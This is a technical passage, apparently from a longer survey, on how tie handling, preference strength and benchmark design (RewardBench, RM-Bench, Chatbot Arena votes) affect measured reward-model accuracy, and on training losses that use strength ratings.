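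Many datasets discard such pairs before anyone calculates accuracy. NVIDIA's filters for HelpSteer2-Preference keep about 70% of the original pairs. A hypothetical reward model with 75% accuracy on the remaining pairs and 50% on the discarded ones would have 67.5% accuracy on the full set. There is a good reason to filter, because a label that annotators can't agree on is a poor test of a model, but the higher score applies only to pairs on which people broadly agreed.

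Leaving out human ties has a similar effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from two language models. People tended to declare ties more often when the two models were more evenly matched (the correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575). Among the closest match-ups, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Discarding ties therefore removes mainly close comparisons, and the paper calls the resulting estimates optimistic.

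*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often GPT-4 agreed with human votes when comparing pairs of chat answers. With ties included, and GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66% over 1,343 votes. Without ties, it was 85% over 859 votes. That is about 886 agreements in the larger set and 730 in the smaller, so GPT-4 agreed with people on roughly 156 of the 484 votes left out. This is 32%, about the same as the 33% the paper gives for random judges choosing among three verdicts. Random agreement without ties is 50%, so the 66% and the 85% should be compared with different baselines.

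Reward models for video show the same jump. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports results on a set of human comparisons of generated videos, with and without ties (pairs that people had judged equal). The VideoReward model scored 59.69% on overall preference with ties and 73.66% without them. For visual quality alone, it scored 53.21% and 75.58%. Both ways of scoring are valid, but comparing one model's 74% with another's 60% would be meaningless if only the first excluded ties.

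Some models also declare ties themselves, and a benchmark can drop those pairs, count them as wrong or treat them as coin flips. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), which introduced the video benchmark, used coin flips when it calculated accuracy on pairs that people had not rated as ties. According to *IsoVRBench* (2026), published benchmarks usually drop the pairs. In its own tests, VisionReward declared ties on 21% of pairs and was right on 71.3% of the rest, ahead of PickScore, which had 69.7% and no ties. VisionReward would fall behind PickScore under either of the other rules, with roughly 56% if ties counted as wrong and about 67% if they were treated as coin flips. Dropping the pairs lets a model skip the ones that are hardest for it to judge, and it means that each model is scored on a different mix of pairs.

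### Pair counts and fixed mixes

The simplest remedy is to publish accuracy for each level along with the number of pairs in it. Readers can then recalculate the headline for any mix and estimate the sampling error. *DualEval* (2026) does this for subject areas instead of strength levels, with two reward models tested on the same human choices:

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
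|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy is 75.3% for the proprietary model and 61.9% for the other. If every domain counts equally, the figures are 76.8% and 63.3%. The proprietary model leads by 13 to 14 points either way, so the mix of domains hardly affects this comparison. For a developer whose prompts are 70% coding and 10% each of the other domains, the lead would be 15.3 points. Developers can't reweight the results by difficulty, because the table doesn't break down accuracy by preference strength and the test excluded ties.

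One can compare results from different test sets by calculating Σ w_k a_k with the same weights w_k for every model, whatever the mix of pairs in its own test set. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Keiding and Clayton trace it to 1844, when the actuary Neison recalculated the average age at death in English districts as if each had London's age distribution. In the invented example above, weighting clear and close pairs equally gives model A 75% and model B 70%, which ranks them correctly.

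Some benchmarks already fix the weights of their subject areas. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores each of six domains and takes the unweighted average, so adding a thousand easy questions to one domain wouldn't give that domain more weight, though it could still raise the domain's score. Fixed weights control only the property used to form the groups, so the mix of clear and close pairs within each subject area can still vary.

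Reweighting makes the result less precise if it gives a lot of weight to a level with few pairs. For 1,000 pairs split 5/15/30/50 across the four levels, with the accuracies of Llama 2's helpfulness model, the standard error of the ordinary headline accuracy is about 1.5 points. Weighting the four levels equally raises it to 1.9 points, because a quarter of the score then depends on 50 "significantly better" pairs. A level with no pairs can't be reweighted.

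No choice of weights is neutral. Pearson and Tocher noted in 1915 that different standard populations give different answers, and that people would usually object to any one of them. Equal weights are easy to understand but don't match any real set of responses. For training a policy, the mix of preference strengths among pairs of its own current responses is more relevant, and annotators could estimate it by rating a few hundred new pairs. The choice of weights doesn't affect the accuracy gap between two models if that gap is the same at every preference level. It matters a good deal for Llama 2's two reward models, whose gap on the helpfulness set ranges from 2.5 to 16.1 points. Kitagawa warned that no single summary could replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates.

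Reweighting also doesn't help if the strength levels aren't comparable. Giving "slightly better" the same weight in Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference wouldn't change the fact that it covers different pairs in each. Westergaard advised dividing death-rate data until a further division no longer changed the result. For reward models, this would mean splitting each strength level by subject, prompt difficulty or the source of the responses. If two test sets still give different accuracies for "slightly better" coding pairs written by the same policy, the mix of strengths and subjects can't be the reason.

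## What do reward-model benchmarks show about easy and hard pairs?

Most published reward-model scores come from public benchmarks, which rarely record how strongly anyone preferred the chosen response. Researchers instead make some pairs easy and others hard, for example by matching correct code with code that has a bug. They can usually check which response is right, so a low score on these pairs is better evidence of model error than a low score on Llama 2's close pairs, where the annotators may have disagreed. But a pair can be hard for a reward model even when people would strongly prefer one response.

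### Pairs with a known answer

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, which they call the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, as an alternative to the test sets of earlier RLHF projects. They thought annotator disagreement capped accuracy on those sets at 60 to 70%, though that range is closer to an agreement rate than to an accuracy ceiling. In *RewardBench*, people chose or verified the better response in every pair, so a good reward model should in principle get all of them right.

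The 2,985 pairs fall into four sections. Chat (358 pairs) and Chat Hard (456) cover conversation. Safety (740) tests whether a model scores refusals higher when a request is dangerous and answers higher when it is harmless. Reasoning (1,431) compares correct code or mathematics with a faulty version.

Roughly, Chat compares a good response with a bad one, and Chat Hard compares a great response with a good one. The 105 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers that language models have graded out of 10, fit this pattern. In Chat, 28 of these pairs compare an answer graded 10 with one graded 1, and 40 compare a 9 with an answer graded 2 to 5. The 37 pairs in Chat Hard compare a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6.

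But those 37 pairs are only 8% of Chat Hard. Another 70% are adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset, in which the rejected response typically looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, an annotator who noticed this should rate the chosen response "much better", because only that response follows the instructions. So in most Chat Hard pairs, one response is much better even though the two look similar in quality.

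Reward models are less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' model for HelpSteer2-Preference scored 98.0% on Chat and 85.7% on Chat Hard before weight extrapolation, which pushes a model's weights further in the direction that training moved them. Starling-RM-34B, the leader when RewardBench appeared in March 2024, scored 96.9% on Chat and 59.0% on Chat Hard.

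Wrong labels could still explain some of the gap. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the model ranks a share q of the pairs correctly, the earlier formula for accuracy on noisy labels becomes

measured accuracy − 50% = (q − 50%) × (1 − 2e).

For a perfect model to score 85.7% on Chat Hard, one label in seven would have to be wrong. That is unlikely, because people verified the labels and expert reviewers upheld 98% of the difficult ones they checked. The formula also shows that random label errors pull accuracy towards 50% but never past it. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a smaller relative of the 2024 leader, scored 43.5% on Chat Hard, nearly three standard errors below 50%, so it must have tended to score the wrong responses higher.

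### A mix fixed by design

The usual RewardBench score is the plain mean of the four section scores, so each section has a weight of 25% however many pairs it contains. One Chat pair therefore counts as much as four Reasoning pairs. Every model is scored with the same weights, but different weights could change which model ranks highest.

The first leaderboard gave equal weight to five sections, four newer ones and one made up of older preference datasets. UltraRM-13b scored 71.3%, slightly ahead of Tulu-2-dpo-7b at 70.4%. Without the older datasets, it would have been 6.4 points behind. UltraRM-13b did best of the top twenty models on the older datasets but very badly on Safety.

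*RewardBench 2*, the 2025 successor to *RewardBench*, gives six domains equal weight in its average, and its top two models would also change places if every prompt counted equally instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to judge responses, scored 77.2%, and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7%. With equally weighted prompts, QRM-Gemma would lead by 83.0% to 78.9%. Gemini's largest advantages are in mathematics and following precise instructions, which together supply 18% of the prompts but a third of the score.

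### Four responses instead of two

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original *RewardBench*. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished requests from real users, and some of its domains are new and difficult. One tests whether a response obeys a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Another contains factual errors, some that language models made on their own and some that they were told to make. Reward models had the most trouble with the unprompted errors, which suggests that tests with deliberate errors are easier than real use.

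The format changed too. In all domains except one, the model now has to give the single correct response a higher score than three wrong ones, and random guessing gets only 25%. This lowers scores even if the responses are no harder to judge. Suppose that a model ranks the correct response above any one wrong response with probability p. If the three wrong responses are equally tempting, the Bradley-Terry model extends to

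P(correct response scores highest) = p / (3 − 2p).

A model with 94% accuracy on pairs would then pick the correct response from four 84% of the time. If it were always right on 88% of the prompts and chose at random on the rest, it would pick the correct response 91% of the time. So if its score fell by 20 points, the change from two responses to four would account for roughly 3 to 10 of them, and the harder material for the rest.

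The formula also helps with *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark that reports both kinds of accuracy. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one question, in different styles, and four versions of the prompt, each written to suit one response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored these differences and always favoured the same response would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four, since each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three.

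The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70% of the pairs correctly but put the right response first in only about 49% of the sets. Zhou and Li conclude that high accuracy on pairs doesn't necessarily make a model good at picking the best response. They are right in practice, since this model would choose wrongly about half the time. But the drop is no larger than one should expect from the format, because the formula gives 44% for a model with 70% accuracy on pairs. Language models wrote the prompts and people inspected a fifth of the items, so the labels could contain more errors than labels based on whether code passes a test.

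The precise-instruction domain of *RewardBench 2* has much more reliable labels, because a program checked whether each response met the constraint. QRM-Gemma got only 37.2% of these sets right, which corresponds to about 64% on pairs. Llama 2's helpfulness model had almost the same overall accuracy on its own test set, but label noise could explain much of that shortfall and very little of QRM-Gemma's. However, a well-written response that breaks the constraint might be more useful than a poor one that obeys it. *RewardBench 2* took all the responses to a prompt from the same language model to keep their quality similar, and dropped the constraints that damaged the writing most.

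The table's top score, 77.2%, dates from mid-2025, so newer models may well have passed it. RMGAP included newer reward models, and its results show that a benchmark could still be hard for them in 2026.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain is the exception to the four-response format. It has 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

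A model that scores the seven colours between 3.0 and 3.4 and "brown" at 1.0 meets both conditions. If it instead scores red at 4.0, violet at 1.2 and brown at 1.0, the order is still correct, so ordinary accuracy can't detect that the model arbitrarily scores red far above violet.

The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* is a rare test of how a reward model treats responses of equal quality. Scores vary more on Ties than on Safety, with the leading models scoring from about 61 to 88 on Ties. Large reward models tend to do better on Ties.

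### The same answers in another style

*RM-Bench* (2024) changes the difficulty of a pair without changing which answer is correct. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, and three versions of both: a short one, a longer one, and a longer one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Any correct version can meet any incorrect one, which makes nine pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such biases from reward models, explains how these form the benchmark's three settings:

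| Setting | Style of the two responses | A model that judges only by style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | the correct response is longer or more formatted | 100% |
| Normal | both have the same style | 50% |
| Hard | the incorrect response is longer or more formatted | 0% |

The last column assumes a model that always prefers the more elaborate response and guesses when the styles match. Such a model would average 50%, the same as random scoring.

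Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models at the time, had an average accuracy of 70.1% but only 46.6% in the hard setting. Each setting supplies three of the nine pairs, so its accuracy in the other two settings must have averaged about 82%. Most of the models *RM-Bench* tested were below 50% in the hard setting. As the formula for RewardBench showed, random label errors can't push accuracy below 50%, so these models were scoring style above substance.

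The 35-point fall has a different cause from the similar one in Llama 2's safety table. The correct response is equally correct in the easy and hard settings, and an annotator who followed NVIDIA's guidelines would put correctness before formatting in both. But a person in a hurry might well make the same mistake as the model. If enough annotators did, their labels would train a new reward model to prefer elaborate answers, and that preference would raise its score on a test set with similar labels.

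### Similar responses in real votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead kept the votes of ordinary users in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models and votes from about 6,000 people. The researchers excluded ties when calculating accuracy, which they reported for the full set and for subsets such as pairs with similar responses.

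Across the 13 trained reward models in the tables, average accuracy is 61.0% on the full set and 60.5% on similar responses, and four of the models do slightly better on the similar responses. If similar responses made close pairs, accuracy should have fallen sharply, as it did on close pairs in Llama 2. Average accuracy is also about the same on hard prompts (61.1%) as on easy ones (60.7%).

The most likely explanation is that the similarity of two responses is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one of them. Two solutions to an equation may differ only by a wrong sign in the last line, yet most people who checked would choose the same one. Two poems may have nothing in common and still divide readers evenly. The description of the scoring doesn't define "similar", so the subset may depend on length or wording. Dropping the tied votes also removes many of the closest pairs from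 both sets. These results don't contradict Llama 2's, because the pairs aren't sorted by how much anyone preferred the winner.

Another subset has a much larger effect. It contains pairs in which the shorter response won:

| Reward model | All pairs | Similar responses | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 65.84% | 55.81% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.92% | 64.05% | 39.23% |
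| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37% | 62.83% | 54.67% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 57.74% | 62.65% |
| Length baseline | 59.81% | 61.30% | 6.10% |

The length baseline favours longer responses regardless of content. It beats five of the 13 trained reward models on the full set and eight on the similar responses. A reward model with 60% accuracy on these votes may therefore have learned little beyond a preference for length.

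Some of the fall in the last column would happen to any model, because the same vote determines both the label and which pairs enter the subset, much as with Llama 2's strength ratings. But this can't explain why Starling-RM-34B loses 24 points while Nemotron gains three.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 questions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and checked every response automatically. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, Athene-RM-70B chose the right one 69% of the time on average, and the other reward models they list did so between 56% and 64% of the time.

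That accuracy is hardly better than on the human votes, although these labels contain far less noise. A few right answers may be lucky guesses, but the researchers discarded questions that a language model nearly always got wrong, where lucky guesses would be most common. Low accuracy on human votes could therefore also be largely due to the reward model rather than noisy labels. The comparison doesn't prove this, because finding a mistake in a graduate-level physics answer takes knowledge that isn't needed to judge two holiday plans.

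### Do the same models lead on easy and hard pairs?

On the first RewardBench leaderboard, a high rank on Chat was a poor predictor of rank on Chat Hard. Among the top twenty models, Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored highest on Chat (98.0%) and second lowest on Chat Hard. Three sizes of the Qwen1.5 chat model took the top three places on Chat Hard (67 to 70%) and the bottom three on Chat (54 to 62%). The correlation between the two columns is −0.54 with these three models and 0.13 without them.

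The published top twenty somewhat exaggerates this effect, because a model that is weak on one section must be strong on another to make the list, which lowers the correlation. Still, models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual sections. Starling-RM-7B-alpha averaged 74.7% and Zephyr-7b-alpha 73.6%, but Zephyr scored nearly 20 points higher on Chat Hard.

Rankings in RM-Bench also depend on the setting. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that models that score several qualities separately, such as correctness and verbosity, tend to do badly in the easy and normal settings but are not among the worst in the hard one. The paper attributes this to the models including style in their scores. If two responses have the same style but the model wrongly scores one as more verbose, that error can outweigh a real difference in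 correctness.

Among the human votes, the ranking of reward models depends heavily on response length and hardly at all on how similar the responses are. The same four trained reward models lead, in the same order, on all pairs and on pairs of similar responses. On pairs where the shorter response won, Nemotron rises from ninth place to first, and Starling-RM-34B drops from third to twelfth.

Rankings thus change most when the hard pairs share a feature that misleads some models more than others, such as length, formatting or an answer to the wrong question. Pairs that are merely close in quality don't necessarily change the rankings. On the helpfulness set, Llama 2's helpfulness model beat the safety model at every strength level, though by less on closer pairs. A benchmark's hard section can therefore reveal weaknesses that a split by rated strength would spread across all the levels, which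 is a good reason to report both.

### Do better scores lead to better language models?

Developers mainly want a benchmark to predict which reward model will be most useful. One simple use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models this way, having each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since both tasks involve picking the best of several responses.

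In a harder test, the same researchers used each of 17 reward models to train one language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the model being trained, or because their training prompts differed from those used with PPO. The researchers call a high score necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results, and recommend copying the method behind a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

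Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a copy of that model on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena users then compared the models in 12,190 blind votes. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original.

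Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results better than any other measure, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.71 for accuracy on all the human votes and 0.70 for accuracy on pairs of similar responses, so this supposedly harder subset did not predict the results any better. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and small differences among top-scoring models are a poor basis for prediction.

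A reward model's score in its weakest category was a slightly better predictor than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness of the reward model during training, so even one bad category would hurt the result. The idea is plausible, but they tried many combinations of measures on only nine models, and the improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Scores on the hardest subset alone can also be misleading. Nemotron was the best reward model on pairs where the shorter response had won, but the copy of the language model trained on its labels finished last of the nine.

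## Can training on preference strength raise accuracy on close pairs?

Developers can use strength ratings to train a reward model as well as to test one. The ordinary loss treats a pair rated "slightly better" the same as one rated "significantly better", and several methods change that. If such a method raises accuracy on close pairs, the model trained without it can't have reached the accuracy ceiling there, so part of its shortfall was model error rather than label noise. If the method doesn't raise accuracy, the model may still have been below the ceiling, because the method itself may be ineffective. Llama 2 reports accuracy at each strength level for its margin loss, whereas the main results for the other methods are averages.

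### Llama 2's margin loss

Meta's loss for one pair subtracts a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. From the strongest rating to the weakest, the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the small ones were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, a model that scores the chosen response 3 points higher still has a loss of 0.69, which is what the ordinary loss gives for two equal scores. These are the accuracies on the helpfulness test set, in percent:

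| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Both margins raise accuracy most on the clearest pairs, the small margin by 1.3 points and the large one by 1.6. On "slightly better" pairs, the gains are 0.6 and 0.7 points. On the closest pairs, the small margin raises accuracy by half a point and the large one lowers it by 0.2. If all four levels of preference strength had the same number of pairs, the clearest pairs would account for nearly half of the small margin's total gain and about 60% of the large margin's.

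The loss function explains this pattern. As the gap d between the two scores widens, the loss falls at a rate of sigmoid(m − d), where m is the margin. At a gap of 1, this rate is 0.27 for every pair under the ordinary loss. The large margins raise it to 0.88 for "significantly better", 0.73 for "better" and 0.50 for "slightly better", and leave it at 0.27 for the lowest level. With levels of equal size, the lowest level's share of the total would drop from 25% to 11%. Any change in accuracy at the lowest level comes from what the model learns on other pairs.

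The gains may also be luck. All three models scored the same test pairs, so a comparison between two models depends only on the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. If a level has 1,000 pairs and two models differ on 100 of them, a gain of 1.6 points means that one model was right on 58 of the 100 and the other on 42, a difference of 1.6 standard errors. A gain of half a point is a split of about 52 to 48, which chance would often produce. Even if the half-point gain were real, it would show only that the model without a margin was at least half a point below the ceiling on the closest pairs.

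For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs rated in the top two levels of preference strength. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta treated these two levels as the same. If all the remaining pairs count equally, the margin cannot vary with the rating, and the ratings only determine which pairs are included in training. Liu and colleagues object that this discards samples and detail that annotators had spent time on.

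### Multiplying the loss instead

Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss for HelpSteer2-Preference, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength rating:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The effect is much like showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

In the earlier example, the two explanations of the sky's colour scored 2.0 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5. If the annotator rated the first "much better", m is 3. The table also shows the case where the model reverses the two scores.

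| | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order (gap 1.5), loss | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Right order, pull | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Wrong order (gap −1.5), loss | 1.70 | 4.51 | 5.10 |
| Wrong order, pull | 0.82 | 0.99 | 2.45 |

The margin loss for this correct ranking is as high as the ordinary loss would be if the order were reversed. Its gradient is also almost as large when the pair is in the right order as when it is in the wrong one. The scaled loss, like the ordinary loss, has a gradient four and a half times as large when the order is wrong. Since accuracy depends only on order, the scaled loss looks like the better use of the training data. Wang and colleagues worry that high losses on correct predictions could push a model away from those predictions.

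Neither loss puts more weight on close pairs. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength cuts the "slightly better" pairs' share of the weight in HelpSteer2-Preference from about 43% to 24%. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because they expect more labelling errors among slight preferences. They didn't test that claim separately, but it is plausible, since an annotator who picks the worse response usually rates it only slightly better.

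Weighting by strength can also change which response the model learns to score higher. Suppose that for some pairs, 60% of people find the short answer slightly better and 40% find the long one much better. The model would learn to score the short answer higher under the ordinary loss, but the long answer higher under the scaled loss, because the long answer's total weight is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the short answer's is 0.6. The model would then match only 40% of the labels on these pairs, though this may be a sensible way to count strong preferences.

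On RewardBench, whose sections don't correspond to strength levels, the scaled loss did best when the researchers trained each reward model from scratch (that is, from a language model with no earlier training on ratings):

| Loss | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
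| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The ordinary and margin losses tie overall, but the margin loss is 4.1 points ahead on Safety and 3.1 points behind on Reasoning. The scaled loss leads on Chat Hard, where it gets about 15 more of the 456 pairs right than the ordinary loss. This lead is weak evidence about close pairs, because most Chat Hard pairs contain one response that answers the wrong question.

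When the researchers started instead from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the three losses reached 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The order is much the same, which makes the scaled loss's lead more credible, but only the scaled loss improved on the starting model's score of 93.0. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among several checkpoints for each result, which makes a lead of about a point less certain than it would be on a fresh test.

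### Ratings as forecasts of a vote

Liu and colleagues turn the rating into a probability. Their loss uses a number Z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response:

loss = −Z × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − Z) × log sigmoid(−d),

where d is the first response's score minus the second's. With Z = 1 this is the ordinary loss, which always falls as the gap widens. With Z = 0.75 the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and a wider gap raises it again. With Z = 0.5, for a tie, the best gap is zero. The model therefore learns how far apart to keep close responses, which the margin and scaled losses don't teach it.

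The method assumes that annotators' ratings, on average, match the share of people who would prefer a response. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

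If the assumption holds, finer ratings and plain choices give the same answer with unlimited data, but finer ratings are less noisy with limited data. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A. Plain labels are 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.19. If annotators can also declare a tie, half the labels could be 1 and half 0.5, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06. For an evenly split pair, allowing ties could reduce the variance from 0.25 to zero. The gain in precision is therefore largest on pairs that divide people, where plain labels are noisiest. This is the best theoretical reason to expect strength ratings to help on close pairs.

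The assumption fails when people agree about a small difference. If only one of two summaries has a typo, nearly everyone might call the clean one slightly better, and Z should then be near 1. A label of 0.75 would understate that agreement, though it would still favour the clean summary.

Liu and colleagues compared plain choices, three-level ratings, five-level ratings and the exact share of annotators who prefer each response. Finer feedback raised accuracy, both on data like the training set and on different data. Measuring the exact share for ordinary pairs would take very many annotators, so these labels presumably came from a stand-in for human annotators. If so, the experiment is a good test of how the method performs when its assumption holds, but a weaker test of whether real ratings satisfy that assumption.

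Their second experiment is more relevant to close pairs. They replaced some of the untied training pairs with tied ones, keeping the total number the same, and found that a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model. The other losses can't use ties because a tie has no winner. But ties can teach a model which differences to ignore. For example, if people often call two answers equal when one is just longer, the model learns not to score the longer one higher.

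### A model of how people rate

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, multipliers and probabilities such as 0.75 are numbers that someone picked by hand. They start instead from an account of how ratings come about. An annotator perceives the true score gap plus a random error, and reports the level into which the result falls. If "slightly better" covers the range between two learned cut-offs, a and b, its probability at a score gap of d is

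P("slightly better") = sigmoid(b − d) − sigmoid(a − d).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. In the symmetric version, the cut-offs for preferring one response mirror those for preferring the other.

With invented cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5, the loss for a "slightly better" pair is lowest, at 1.41, when the score gap is 1. It rises to 1.63 at a gap of zero and 2.24 at a gap of 3, so the model is penalized more for scoring the chosen response far too high than for scoring the two responses the same. The model could keep lowering its loss by enlarging all the scores and cut-offs together, so the researchers added a penalty on large cut-offs.

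They trained three base language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with each loss, which gives six comparisons. Averaged over all six, the published accuracies are:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 39.1% |
| Fixed probabilities | 73.8% | 59.9% | 34.2% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 39.3% |

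The ordinal loss has the best average on both benchmarks, but it led in only three of the six comparisons on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. Replacing plain labels with probabilities, as Liu and colleagues recommend, did worst, although the probabilities were fixed values, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference, and didn't come from better instructions to annotators. Training on preference strength didn't stop the models from scoring style above substance. In the hard setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, every loss averaged below 40%.

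Individual results vary a lot. With HelpSteer2 data, the scaled loss scored 5.1 points higher than the margin loss on RewardBench with one base model and 4.5 points lower with another. The main tables also leave out the ordinary loss, so they don't show whether training on preference strength works better than ignoring it.

A separate analysis does include the ordinary loss, and reports 433 errors on RewardBench for it and 282 for the ordinal loss. The ordinal count doesn't fit the main results. The ordinal model's published scores on Chat, Chat Hard and Safety imply about 220 errors across those three sections. That would leave only about 60 errors among the 1,431 Reasoning pairs, too few for its published Reasoning score of 80.4%. The count probably comes from a different training run.

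In the same analysis, the score gaps on wrong answers averaged 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the ordinary model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous cases. However, the penalty on large cut-offs also keeps its scores small. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by eight would make its gaps about as small without changing any ranking. RewardBench has no strength ratings to check whether the ordinal model's remaining errors are on close pairs.

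In one experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved ratings up or down one step. A "slightly better" pair became either "better" or a tie, but never a win for the other response. With every training label shifted, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. With three quarters of the labels shifted, it was 80.8%, so differences of a few points between runs seem to be common. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. It also suggests that, at least on this benchmark, the exact strength of a preference added little to the model's accuracy, and most of the useful information was in which response was preferred.

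### Keeping or dropping close pairs

Some researchers remove close pairs from the training data, as Meta did for Llama 3. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues against this. The paper studies DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so its results concern the policy's responses rather than a reward model's accuracy on close pairs.

One study defines a pair's difficulty by the difference between the scores that language models gave the two responses. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, around half of the pairs differ by less than one point. The researchers trained three policies, each on 5,000 pairs from a different difficulty group. The easiest pairs produced the best policy and the hardest produced the worst. The policy trained on the easiest pairs also ranked more pairs correctly during training, but that is weak evidence that it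 ranks better, because each policy was measured on its own training pairs and easy pairs are easier to rank.

To remedy this, they first applied DPO to the easier pairs, then trained the policy to imitate the chosen response in each of the 7,387 pairs that differed by less than half a point. On three benchmarks judged by language models, this worked better than ordinary DPO and several variants. But imitation doesn't use the rejected response. The result shows that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth copying, which could be true even if each had been picked at random from two good answers. It doesn't show that a model can learn from those pairs which response people prefer.

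SelectiveDPO, one of the methods that Pang and colleagues compare with their own, drops difficult pairs, which it identifies by a DPO model's loss on held-out pairs. This definition can disagree with the one based on language models' scores. If a careless annotator prefers an incorrect answer to a correct one, the pair will probably have a high loss and count as difficult, even though the language models' scores may be far apart. Dropping it would remove a clear pair with a wrong label. Two responses with the same score can also differ in a way that people notice. Neither definition uses human strength ratings, so a finding about "difficult" pairs under either one may not hold for pairs that people rated "slightly better".

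The main argument for dropping close pairs also applies more to policies than to reward models. When two responses are nearly identical, DPO can make both less likely, including the one people chose, which Pang and colleagues call likelihood displacement. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores responses rather than generating them.

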